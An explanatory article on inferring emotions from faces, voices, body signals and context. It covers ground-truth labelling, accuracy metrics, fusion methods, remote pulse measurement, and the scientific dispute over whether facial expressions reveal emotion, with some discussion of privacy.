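# Inferring emotions and mental states from sensors in everyday products: methods, accuracy and privacy

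## What it means for a machine to infer a feeling

Emotion inference means estimating what a person feels from data about them. The data can come from a camera, a microphone, a watch, a phone, a car or the text of a chat. Researchers call each kind of signal a "modality" and use "fusion" for combining several modalities into one estimate. Laws usually call emotion inference "emotion recognition". In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden, Prégent (2026) places it within affective computing, a wider field that also includes machines that simulate emotions.

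The field dates from 1995, when Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing*, a technical report of the MIT Media Laboratory, named it and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". (Prégent gives 1997, the year of Picard's book of the same title.) Picard also distinguished between emotional state, experience and expression. A person's emotional state is the condition they are in during an emotion, their emotional experience is what they consciously perceive of it, and their emotional expression is what they reveal, willingly or not. Because no one else can observe a person's emotional state directly, Picard used "recognizing emotions" to mean only measuring outward behaviour that corresponds, with high probability, to an underlying emotion.

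That restriction is easy to forget. Prégent recounts an OpenAI event in May 2024 at which a researcher asked ChatGPT to assess his emotions from his face. The model answered that he looked happy, "with a big smile", and added that he seemed to be in a great mood. It inferred the mood from the smile visible in the video.

### Emotion, mood, stress, intention and disorder

In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), the psychologist Paul Ekman distinguished emotions from moods mainly by how long they last. He proposed that an emotion usually lasts seconds, while a mood lasts hours or days and is saturated with a related emotion, as irritability is with anger. The evidence was preliminary, and other researchers he cites held that an emotion could last up to several hours. When people told Ekman that they had felt an emotion for 15 or 20 minutes, he saw several separate expressions of it on the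 videotape. He concluded that people add up a series of short episodes when they report on themselves, which matters for anyone who collects emotion labels.

Stress is the response of body and mind to a demand that a person finds hard to meet. It often comes with fear or anger, but its bodily signs, such as a fast pulse, also occur during exercise and pleasant excitement. An intention is a plan to act. People can be furious without planning to hurt anybody, and can plan to hurt somebody while calm.

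A mental disorder is also distinct from a feeling. Yale Medicine's *Mood Disorder*, a short reference entry, describes a mood disorder as a mental health condition that can bring persistent sadness, irritability or elevated mood and can significantly affect daily functioning. A clinician has to assess persistence and impairment over time and cannot establish either from a single sad afternoon.

Products blur these categories because the same sensor reading can be given any of their names. A watch that registers a fast pulse and sweating skin for ten minutes has measured bodily activation. Labelling that reading "stressed" adds a claim about the cause, and labelling it "low mood" adds a claim about the rest of the day. Each added claim needs its own evidence. To validate a detector of intentions, for instance, a developer would have to know what people went on to do, and to validate a detector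 of depression, the developer would have to know who had a diagnosis.

### From sensor to action

Picard gives the example of a computer that teaches the piano. A camera films the pupil's face while the keyboard records the notes. Software then reduces these recordings to features, which are numbers that summarise the part of the signal thought to matter. Prégent explains that the usual features for a face are the distances key points have moved from their positions in the neutral face. For the playing, a feature might be the number of wrong notes in a minute.

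Next, the system turns features into a label. In the oldest designs, a programmer writes the rule by hand. In Prégent's example, the system classifies a person's state as "surprise" if their heart rate is above 120, their eyes are wide and their mouth is open. A person running for a bus could meet these conditions without being surprised. In machine learning, the software instead learns a statistical pattern from labelled examples. With deep learning, it can also work out its own features from the recordings.

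Picard sketched a model that also takes time into account. It has three hidden states (interest, joy and distress), a probability of moving from each state to each other one, and a probability of each observation, such as a change in the voice, given each state. An algorithm then computes the sequence of states that best explains a series of observations, though that sequence can be wrong.

Finally, the system acts on the label. If the pupil seems pleased and plays well, Picard's piano-teaching program offers harder exercises. If the pupil seems frustrated and makes many errors, it slows down and encourages them. Distress without errors is harder to handle. Picard notes that the cause might be a moving requiem or a stuck piano key, and that the program might need to ask for more information. The label "distress" could be correct in both cases, but the program couldn't choose a response from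 the label alone because it leaves out the cause.

Every stage also produces data that somebody can keep: the video, the features, the label and a log of what the program did.

- Consent is a person's free and informed agreement to a stated use of their data, which they can refuse or later withdraw.
- Biometric data are data that come from technical processing of a person's body or behaviour, though laws draw the boundary in different places.
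- Privacy by design means building limits on collection, use and retention into a product from the start.

The piano teacher could, for example, compute its label on the device and delete the video at once (on-device processing). That would reduce what leaks, but the camera would still sense a brother who walks through the picture, without anyone having asked him. He is a bystander, a person sensed by a device that someone else owns or operates. The camera also collects data about him without his doing anything, which researchers call passive sensing.

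### Three views of emotion

Which labels should a system choose from? The answer depends on what emotions are, and psychologists disagree about that.

Ekman argued that there are several basic emotions, including anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, which are separate states that evolved to deal with fundamental tasks of life. In his account, each has a distinctive signal and physiology, starts quickly and ends soon. He also considered each emotion a family of related states. For example, he and a colleague described more than 60 expressions of anger, which share lowered brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. This view suits engineers because it gives them a short list of labels with a visible sign for each.

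Ekman was more careful in his paper, however, than many who use it. He wrote that amusement, relief, pride and contentment all share one kind of smile, so even on his theory a face may show that a feeling is pleasant without showing which one it is. He also thought that observers could infer an emotion most safely when several bodily systems changed together, not just the face. How well faces reveal emotions at all is a separate dispute.

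In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) described feelings on two scales, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal, sometimes called activation (from calm to activated). He arranged feelings around a circle on these axes, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90 and distress at 135. He asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and then place the categories in a circle. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted. "Happy" came out at about 8 degrees and "excited" at about 49.

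A system built on this view outputs two numbers, for pleasantness and activation, instead of the name of an emotion. This avoids forcing a vague feeling into a category, but it loses information. "Afraid" and "angry" are both unpleasant and activated, so they lie close together on Russell's circle, and the two numbers would barely separate a frightened driver from an enraged one. Russell's evidence came from how people sort words and describe their own feelings, so it does not show that a camera or a pulse sensor can find a person's place on the circle.

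A third group of psychologists holds that the brain constructs emotions by combining sensations from the body with the situation and with concepts learned earlier in life. In an example from Angkasirisan (2024), *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, a brain that anticipates meeting a bear, and the unpleasant feelings an attack would bring, may categorise the experience as fear. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023) explain in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* that, if the theory is right, no emotion category has a specific facial expression or bodily pattern. A detector would then have to identify something that varies with person, culture and occasion, and would need a good deal of information about all three.

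Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides by proposing that basic emotion theories explain emotion while the constructed theory explains feeling. A reply, *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejects that division and calls the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable". Engineers have mostly proceeded without waiting for the dispute to be settled. According to *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation*, a 2026 review, affective computing mainly uses either discrete categories or dimensions such as valence and arousal. The choice is often one of convenience. Picard said in 1995 that a small set of categories or dimensions simplifies the modelling problem, whether or not anyone has shown that basic emotions exist.

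### Three sources of ground truth

To train or test a system, a developer needs labels to treat as correct. These labels are called the ground truth, although they are usually somebody's judgement. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) lists three kinds of label: observed, self-assessed and intended.

Suppose a woman whose father is in hospital takes part in a laboratory study. The experimenter plays a comedy clip to amuse her. She smiles, partly out of politeness, but feels sad throughout. An observer who watches the recording labels it "happy", the woman ticks "sad", and the experimenter, who labels the recording by the clip's purpose, enters "amused". If a system outputs "happy", it is right by the observer's label, nearly right by the experimenter's and wrong by the woman's.

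Developers most often use observers to label emotions, and *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) gives three reasons. It is easier to employ outside annotators than to collect self-reports, several annotators can label the same moment to even out their differences, and annotators judge from outward behaviour, as the software does. A system trained on their labels therefore learns what people appear to feel, which may differ from what they actually feel.

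The emotions people report can differ widely from those observers infer. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that participants reported in customer-service conversations with the labels that independent annotators gave to the same messages. Agreement averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In some mismatches, participants reported annoyance but annotators labeled the message neutral. A company using emotion inference to find unhappy customers would want to avoid this kind of error.

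Labeling data by the emotion the experimenter meant to evoke takes little work, because every participant who sees the same clip gets the same label. *CAST-Phys* (2025) showed 61 people eighteen videos meant to evoke nine combinations of valence and arousal. Participants' own reports matched the intended labels fairly well overall, but they varied, particularly on arousal. For several combinations, people agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant but differed on how intense it was.

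Self-report is the only one of the three that draws on the person's experience, but language, culture and how the person interprets a feeling all influence the answer. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* cites earlier work in which self-assessed labels were the hardest of the three to predict.

Memory adds to the difficulty, so researchers try to limit its effect by asking people how they feel at the time. In ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts people several times a day to answer a few short questions about their current feelings. The researchers then match each answer to sensor data from the surrounding minutes or hours. This lets them study feelings in ordinary life, outside experiments where someone else chooses the clip. But the method yields only a handful of labels a day, people skip prompts when they are busy, and researchers have to decide how long a stretch of data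 each answer covers. If Ekman was right that emotions last seconds, a label covering an hour describes something closer to a mood.

### Scoring an estimate

Accuracy is the share of all samples that a system labels correctly. It misleads when one label is much more common than the others, as "neutral" usually is in daily life. Imagine 1,000 samples, of which 800 are neutral and 200 are distressed. A program that always answers "neutral" scores 80% and has detected nothing. Compare it with a real detector that makes mistakes in both directions:

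| System | Neutral samples correct | Distressed samples correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "neutral" | 800 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 80% | 50% |
| Imperfect detector | 640 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 76% | 70% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each label, which for the imperfect detector is (80% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 70%. A detector that always gives the same answer scores only 50% with two labels or 33% with three. But balanced accuracy doesn't show how often an alarm is false, which a user would notice. The imperfect detector raises 280 alarms, of which 160 are false, so more than half the people it flags as distressed are not.

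Many systems output a score, say 0.7 for distress, and raise an alarm above some threshold. The area under the curve measures how well the scores rank the samples, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen distressed sample scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A product still needs a threshold, and a good area under the curve does not guarantee a tolerable number of false alarms.

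For scales such as valence, researchers use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Adding a constant error to every estimate does not change ordinary correlation. If five people rate their valence 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a system estimates 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is two points too high. The concordance correlation coefficient accounts for this error by dividing twice the covariance of the two sets by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. In the example, that is 4 ÷ (2 + 2 + 4), or 0.5.

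All these scores also depend on whose data the test contains. In a person-independent test, developers try the system on people whose data was not used to train it, as happens with each new buyer of a product. Picard thought it unnecessary to build a system that works for everyone, because a personal computer could learn the patterns of its one owner. That approach works only if the owner supplies the labels, and it doesn't help with a camera in a public place.

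A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whose ratings are used as ground truth. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained speech and text models on observers' labels for 237 hours of podcasts. They then tested the models on monologues of about two minutes, whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. The speech model's concordance with observers' ratings of arousal was 0.48, but its concordance with the speakers' own ratings was 0.03. For valence, the best text model's concordance fell from 0.64 to about 0.3.

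Better software might not have helped much. When the human observers' ratings were averaged over each monologue, their agreement with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal. On valence, the models were therefore already close to the observers whose ratings had trained them. Agreement was much higher in a second collection of recordings, which contained acted conversations and in which the speakers labelled themselves after watching their own videos. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay before labelling is a likely reason. This is plausible because a person watching a video of themselves is partly in the observer's position.

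They also found that estimated valence matched self-reported valence more closely when speakers were talking about something personally significant, as rated by a language model. Concordance rose to 0.8 in the monologues when the rated significance was high, and fell to nearly zero when it was lowest. The researchers checked only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If the pattern holds, valence estimates from a microphone would be best when people talk about something that matters to them, and would reveal very little during the small talk that fills most of a day.

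## Combining face, voice and body signals: what laboratory tests show

One reason to combine signals is that any one of them can be missing, since a microphone picks up nothing useful from a silent person and a camera loses a face that turns away. D'Mello and Kory (2015) give two more reasons in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*: people express emotion through several channels at once, and any single sign is ambiguous. A furrowed brow, for example, may come from confusion or from squinting at something far away. A second signal can help tell these apart if it doesn't fail in the same way as the first.

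### Early, late and attention-based fusion

Suppose a system has a camera and a microphone and must choose between "happy", "neutral" and "angry".

In early fusion, the software cuts the face and voice recordings into the same stretches of time, say three seconds each. It computes features for each stretch, perhaps 20 numbers for the face and 30 for the voice, and rescales them so that features with large values don't dominate. It then joins them into one list of 50 numbers, which a single classifier learns to turn into a label. This lets the classifier learn combinations, for example that a smile with a flat voice often goes with politeness. In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, Usama and Jung (2026) note the drawback that the signals have to be synchronised.

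Late fusion uses a separate classifier for each modality. Each classifier scores every label, and a simple rule such as averaging or voting combines the scores. Developers can replace one classifier without changing the others. But the rule receives only scores, such as 0.6 for "happy", so it can't account for how a person's smile and voice relate.

Attention-based fusion recalculates how much weight to give the face and the voice at each moment. The software turns each stretch of face and voice data into a list of numbers, and a learned function scores how relevant each list is. The software converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, combines the lists in those proportions and classifies the result. If the relevance scores are 2 for the voice and 0 for the face, the usual conversion (raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total) gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Noise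 from a passing lorry might make the voice's weight much lower. Multimodal language models, which accept images and sound as well as text, also rely on attention.

Usama and Jung compared two of these methods for recognising four emotions from the recorded speech of ten actors and its transcript. Joining the lists gave 76.4% accuracy and attention gave 80.3%, both on actors whose data the system had not trained on.

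### Where the weights come from

In late fusion, the weights can decide the answer. Here the face and the voice disagree:

| | Happy | Neutral | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Voice | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Combined, equal weights | **0.40** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Combined, face 0.3 and voice 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.30 | **0.38** |

With equal weights, "happy" wins with a score of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. With a weight of 0.3 for the face and 0.7 for the other signal, "angry" wins with 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38. The result changes from "happy" to "angry" when the face's weight falls below 0.375, and we can't tell from the scores alone which weighting is right.

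Developers choose how much weight to give each signal by trying many weights on labelled examples and keeping those that give the most correct answers. The weights are therefore only as reliable as the labels. For example, a woman might smile politely at a comedy clip while her father is in hospital. Examples like hers increase the weight on the face if observers supply the labels, but reduce it if participants label their own emotions. Two systems trained on these different labels could each score well on their own labels and still disagree about her.

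Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, measured how much accuracy can depend on the choice of label. They recorded the brain signals of 18 people watching 16 film clips, then trained a model for each person on the first ten clips and tested it on the last six. Accuracy in classifying four emotions was 90.8% when the labels were the emotions the clips were meant to evoke, and 40.7% when they were the emotions the viewers reported.

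Disagreement between the two sets of labels can't explain the whole gap. The labels agreed for 88.9% of the samples, so a model that scored 90.8% on one set should have scored roughly 80% or more on the other. Several clips also came from the same film, so the higher figure may partly reflect the sights and sounds of particular films.

### When a sensor drops out

If the person in the example stops talking, a late-fusion system can give the face all the weight and output "happy" with a score of 0.6, but only if it detects the silence. If the voice classifier keeps running and scores the silence as neutral 0.9, happy 0.05 and angry 0.05, equal weights produce "neutral" with a score of 0.6.

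This is a bigger problem for early fusion, because 30 of the 50 numbers in its list are now missing. Developers can fill the gaps with average values, which keeps the classifier running but adds no information about the person, or they can include examples with gaps in the training data. Attention can learn to give an empty signal little weight, but only if the training data included such signals.

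A corrupted signal can do more damage than a missing one. Usama and Jung point out that a conventional classifier's scores must add up to 1 across the labels, so they cannot represent ignorance. Their design divides each modality's total of 1 between the labels and a separate share for uncertainty. It then combines the modalities using a rule from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of probability. A modality whose uncertainty share reaches 1 has no effect on the result. The rule also measures how strongly the modalities contradict each other. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the audio, their system's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 45.3% for an attention-based system. A real kitchen with a television on and a second person talking could be harder, because those sounds also resemble speech.

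A virtual-reality headset hides the wearer's eyes, brows and forehead the whole time it is worn. Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, found that a standard expression program correctly identified headset wearers' posed expressions only 16% of the time, when guessing among the seven expressions would give about 14%. They then trained their own system on video of the lower face and electrical signals from facial muscles, recorded by sensors in the headset. The F1 score, which combines how many of a system's detections are right with how many cases it finds, was 0.41 for video alone, 0.43 for muscle signals alone and 0.51 for both together. Adding the muscle signals raised recognition of sadness from 17% to 49%, but recognition of anger rose only from 18% to 23%, although anger also involves the brows.

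Another option is to use body sensors only during development. In *BioKD*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a video model partly to imitate a model of brain signals, giving the imitation less weight wherever the brain model seemed unreliable. The finished system needs only a camera. They tested it on DEAP, a widely used dataset in which 32 people rated 40 one-minute music videos while sensors recorded their brains and bodies. On people new to the system, accuracy at telling pleasant from unpleasant feelings rose from 50.7% to 59.1%. The gain is modest, given that results varied by about seven points between runs.

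### Posture and surroundings

A depth camera or a pressure-sensitive seat can also record how people lean, slump and fidget, and software can reduce the recording to features such as the angle of the trunk or the number of shifts per minute. Few researchers have used posture. Of the 90 systems that D'Mello and Kory reviewed, 82% used the voice and 77% the face, but only 13% used body movement.

Posture can be very informative when people sit and work. In 2005, Ashish Kapoor and Rosalind Picard built a system to judge whether children were interested in a computer puzzle. D'Mello and Kory report that its accuracy was 82.0% using posture alone, 66.8% using the face and 57.2% using the state of the game. Using all three together gave 86.5%, only a little more than posture alone.

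The state of the game is an example of context, meaning information about the situation rather than the person. A computer tutor can use context such as how long a student has been working and what feedback it has just given. A frown is easier to interpret if the student has just been told that an answer was wrong.

A system can also infer emotions correctly from context, without sensing the person. The DEAP paper reports average F1 scores of 0.55 for brain signals, 0.56 for other body signals and 0.62 for features of the music videos themselves, such as colour and lighting. Combining all three raised the score only to 0.63. A system that relies on video features estimates how people usually respond, so it will misjudge a viewer who hates a song that everyone else enjoys.

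### A pulse from video of a face

A camera can measure a pulse without touching anyone. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face, and because blood absorbs light, the colour of the skin changes too slightly for people to see. Researchers call the technique remote photoplethysmography.

In its simplest form, the software finds the face in each frame and averages the skin's colour to produce a signal that varies over time. It removes changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, then uses a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, to find the strongest one left. A frequency of 1.2 cycles per second is a pulse of 72 beats per minute. Newer systems use a neural network trained to recover the signal from the video.

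Changing light, head movements, the type of camera and skin tone all affect a signal this faint. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, report a competition that tested how well the technique works in new conditions. Three teams trained their systems on four collections of video. On recordings from one of those collections that weren't used in training, the best average error was 3.2 beats per minute, and the correlation with the true pulse was 0.86. On video of drivers in cars, from a collection outside the required training set, the best error was 10.6 beats per minute and the correlation 0.26. The team that won the first round came last in the second, with an error of almost 18 beats per minute. The scores combine people of all skin tones, so we can't tell from them whether the errors were larger for some groups.

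According to *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), some systems use one camera to record facial appearance and estimate pulse from the same video, then combine the two. This saves the cost of a second sensor, but bad light or a turned head can spoil both signals at once. Someone who agrees to have their expressions analysed may also be revealing their heart rate without realising it.

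Even an exact pulse measurement leaves the person's emotion uncertain. Guo and colleagues measured heart activity with electrodes, a light sensor and a sensor in the seat. All three worked about equally well for distinguishing three or four emotions, with most accuracies between 50% and 80%. The labels were again the emotions the clips were meant to evoke.

### Inter-Stance and the test on new people

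In *Inter-Stance*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 pairs of people in face-to-face conversation. Some pairs knew each other and others were strangers. Beforehand, participants rated their agreement with a list of statements on a scale from −6 to +6. The experimenter then picked three topics for each pair, one they disagreed on, one they agreed on and one that was neutral. The partners discussed each topic for about five minutes without being told each other's views.

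The researchers recorded ordinary, 3D and thermal video of each participant's face, along with voice, pulse, blood pressure, skin conductance and breathing. The software had to classify each conversation as agreement, disagreement or neutral. These labels describe the stance the experimenter had set up, not what anyone felt. Each label covers a whole conversation, so shared laughter in a "disagree" conversation still counts as disagreement. Participants' ratings afterwards suggest the disagreements were fairly mild.

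Accuracy from video was 48.0% on people whose data was not used in training, while guessing among three equally common labels would give 33%. Accuracy rose to 85.6% when the training data included all participants. In that easier set-up, body signals alone reached 67.3%, and video and body signals together reached 89.8%. Zhang and colleagues describe joining the features before classification, but call this late fusion in their results. They give no combined figure for new people, so the 89.8% is weak evidence of how well a product would work for a new buyer.

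The split may well make such a difference because people show their stance in highly personal ways, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but the design allows another explanation. Each pair had only one conversation per stance, so a model trained on some seconds of a conversation and tested on others could get the stance right by recognising the conversation, perhaps from how the two people were sitting.

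This overlap was unavoidable in one part of the experiment, where the researchers trained a separate body-signal model for each pair and reached 89.3%. If they had held back a whole conversation for testing, the training data would have had no examples of that stance. The topics also came in mostly the same order, with the neutral one first, so a model could have predicted the label from any signal that drifts during a session. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record several conversations per stance from each pair and test on whole conversations.

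Hou and colleagues did keep each viewing of a music video entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Accuracy still fell sharply on new people:

| Experiment | Task | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three stances, from video | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| Hou and colleagues | Pleasant or unpleasant, from video | 70.9% | 50.7% |
| Nierula and colleagues | Seven posed expressions, from video and muscle signals | F1 of 0.95 | F1 of 0.51 |

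Differences in how people show their feelings probably explain the middle row, at least in part. Overlap between recordings can't explain it. A model might also learn to recognize the face of somebody who rates most videos as pleasant, and predict that rating whenever it sees that face. An average over new people can also hide large differences between them. Nierula and colleagues tested their system on only two new people, and it scored 0.66 on one and 0.36 on the other.

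The drop is smaller when the task is to describe a face. In the Inter-Stance recordings, the same kind of video model classified new people's expressions as happy, neutral or negative with 73.5% accuracy. Other expression software produced the labels and human coders corrected them, so this figure measures agreement about what a face shows. Inferring a person's opinion of the topic from their face was much harder.

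Picard proposed a computer that learns the patterns of its one owner. This would avoid the drop in accuracy on new people, but field studies of wearables are needed to show whether it works in ordinary life.

### How much fusion helps

D'Mello and Kory compared each of the 90 systems they reviewed, most from 2009 to 2013, with the best single modality in the same study. They expressed the gain as a percentage of the single modality's score, so a rise from 60% to 66% accuracy counts as a gain of 10%. The average gain was 9.83% and the median was 6.60%. In about one system in seven, fusion raised the score by 1% or less, or lowered it.

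The gain from combining signals depended heavily on the type of data. It averaged 12.7% for acted emotions, 8.19% for emotions researchers induced, for example with films, and 4.59% for natural behaviour. These gains are relative, so a 4.59% gain on 60% accuracy adds less than three percentage points. One likely reason for the difference between acted and natural data is that actors express the same emotion in face and voice at the same time, while people in ordinary life often mask one or both. More than half of the systems used acted data, and a fifth used natural data.

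Methods that modelled how the signals depend on each other gained 15.3% on average, about twice as much as early or late fusion. But the studies used different data, so this isn't a direct comparison. When a study tried several methods, D'Mello and Kory counted only the most accurate one, which probably overstates the gain from fusion a little. Half of the studies had 12 participants or fewer, and 62% of the systems weren't tested on people outside their training data. But the type of test made no clear difference to the gain from fusion, so combining signals may help about as much with new people, though from a lower starting accuracy.

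Results from 2026 look broadly similar. By the same measure, combining signals gained about 19% in Nierula and colleagues' study of posed expressions and about 5% in Zhang and colleagues' study of unscripted conversations. Guo and colleagues found that heart, muscle and eye-movement signals worked better together than any one did alone, but no better than brain signals by themselves. This is discouraging for consumer products, few of which measure brain activity.

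Usama and Jung's best system scored 84.3% on the ten actors but 54.8% on about 23,000 clips from ordinary online videos of roughly 1,000 people talking to a camera. The second score is lower partly because the system had to choose among six emotions instead of four.

They also report 82.4% on DEAP, using brain and other body signals to classify four combinations of valence and arousal in people new to the system. This is hard to reconcile with other results on DEAP. The brain-signal model of Hou and colleagues reached only 51.9% for valence and 59.1% for arousal on new people, with just two labels for each. Guo and colleagues got 52.6% with four labels, even though they trained and tested on the same people. Differences in method may explain some of the gap, but until another group comes close to 82.4%, the lower figures are a safer guide to how well emotions can be inferred from a new person's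 body signals.

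## Emotion from facial expressions: the science and Microsoft's withdrawn feature

In the Inter-Stance recordings, software described people's faces much better than it inferred their opinions. Companies that sell emotion inference from faces need software that can both describe a face and infer an emotion from it. For the second step, they have mostly relied on Ekman, who proposed a distinct facial pattern for each basic emotion. Prégent reports that most of these companies based their scientific credibility on his work for more than a decade.

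### From a face to an emotion word

The software first finds the face using a neural network, which draws a box around it. In video, a tracker then follows the box from frame to frame. Many programs also locate points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. They use these points to rotate and scale the face to a standard position, because a tilted head could otherwise look like a crooked smile.

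Next, the software scores facial movements. The standard method is the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks facial movement into numbered action units, each the visible effect of one muscle or a small group of muscles. In action unit 4, for example, the brows lower, and in action unit 12 the corners of the lips rise. The codes describe only these movements, not what the person feels.

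*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how well software detects facial action units. With posed faces, good light and a frontal view, programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time. In a 2017 competition that used less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83% and the F1 score below 0.65. The F1 score is more informative because most action units are absent from most faces, so a program can get many answers right by reporting none. Software has improved since then, but developers still score it against human coders, who don't fully agree with each other.

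The last step turns movements into a word. Barrett and colleagues list the combinations that researchers have proposed for six emotions:

| Emotion | Action units | What the face does |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | Brows lower, upper lids rise, lids and lips tighten |
| Disgust | 10 | Upper lip rises |
| Fear | 1, 2, 5 (or 5, 20) | Brows and upper lids rise (or upper lids rise and lips stretch) |
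| Happiness | 6, 12 | Cheeks rise, lip corners pull up |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15, with 11 or 17 | Inner brows rise, brows lower, lip corners pull down, and the fold beside the nose deepens or the chin rises |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Brows and upper lids rise, jaw drops |

The code for surprise is the first code for fear plus a dropped jaw, so a frightened person whose mouth falls open matches the code for surprise.

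This last step is an inference. A viewer can check "brows lowered, lips tightened" against the picture but can't check "angry" that way, because a person threading a needle might look the same.

Many newer systems skip action units and learn to predict emotion words directly. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) used a network that reduces each video frame to 1,024 numbers, tracks how these change over up to a second, and predicts what share of human raters would choose each of 30 labels. In such a system, human raters make the inference from face to emotion when they label the training data.

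*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* separates recognising the expression a face displays from inferring a hidden state such as felt emotion or pain. Both kinds of system can output "angry", but a system trained and scored on annotators' labels has only been shown to recognise the displayed expression.

### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view, that a person's emotional state can be read from a characteristic set of facial movements. For that to work, people must make those movements often when they feel the emotion (reliability) and seldom otherwise (specificity).

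Reliability was low. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted face on 22% of emotional occasions on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. For anger, Barrett put the rate at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Her later figure, in Scientific American, is about 35% for people in urban cultures, and it includes faces that show only some of the movements of a scowl.

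Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. An invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose a camera samples 1,000 moments of an office worker's week, and she is angry in 40 of them. If she scowls in 25% of the angry moments, she scowls 10 times while angry. If she scowls in 5% of the other 960, from concentration or a headache, that adds 48 scowls. A program that detects every scowl perfectly and labels it "angry" would be right in 10 of 58 cases, or 17%, and would miss 30 of the 40 angry moments.

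Smiles are also an unreliable sign of happiness. Researchers long treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners, as a sign of genuine happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In the first, only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. In the second, 25 of 119 winners did. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

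Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled the evidence in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* In studies that required the full expression, an emotion and its predicted expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13. The rate rose to 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied between samples.

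A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology and exceeds about three-quarters of the pooled effects published in social and personality psychology.

Both readings are reasonable for different purposes. A psychologist may want to know whether emotions influence faces, and a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that they do. A product that labels one person's emotion at one moment needs a much stronger correlation, because at 0.30, differences in expression account for only about 9% (0.30²) of the differences in reported emotion.

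Defenders of basic emotions also argue that people often hide what they feel. In their view, the predicted face is the natural expression of anger, but people suppress it out of politeness or habit. Barrett and colleagues think the variation is too large for this explanation. The dispute makes little difference for a product, because a camera misses anger that doesn't show on the face, whether or not the person suppressed it.

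Neither side has an objective test for anger, so every study in this field relies on somebody's judgement of what people feel, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. If a film clip fails to make people angry, the absence of scowls is not evidence that angry people don't scowl. Their figures therefore reflect both how weakly the face signals emotion and errors in judging what people felt, and a better measure of emotion might raise them.

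Recent experiments suggest that joy is easier to detect than anger or sadness. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported the most anger in the condition meant to make them angry and the most sadness in the condition meant to make them sad, but their measured facial expressions of anger and sadness did not differ significantly between conditions. Expressed joy did differ, but it was about as high in the anger condition as in the joy condition. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found strong correlations between self-reported joy and positive expression scores, but no significant correlation between self-reported sadness and negative ones. Participants watched videos passively, which may have kept their sad expressions too faint to measure.

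### Why posed faces look easier

People asked to pose an emotion come much closer to the predicted expressions than people who are feeling one. Barrett and colleagues compared studies of both kinds and found that the difference was sometimes large. They suggest that posing reveals people's beliefs about how emotions look on the face, which may be stereotypes.

This matters for software because many of the people in early training photographs were acting. Prégent also objects that these collections used still close-ups that left out the surroundings, and repeats Barrett's example of a cropped picture of a woman with her mouth wide open and her eyes tightly shut, apparently in terror. The full picture shows Serena Williams celebrating after winning the 2008 US Open.

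Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes research on photographs of famous actors portraying emotions. Even these skilled actors made a variety of faces for the same emotion, and similar faces did not reliably correspond to the same emotion.
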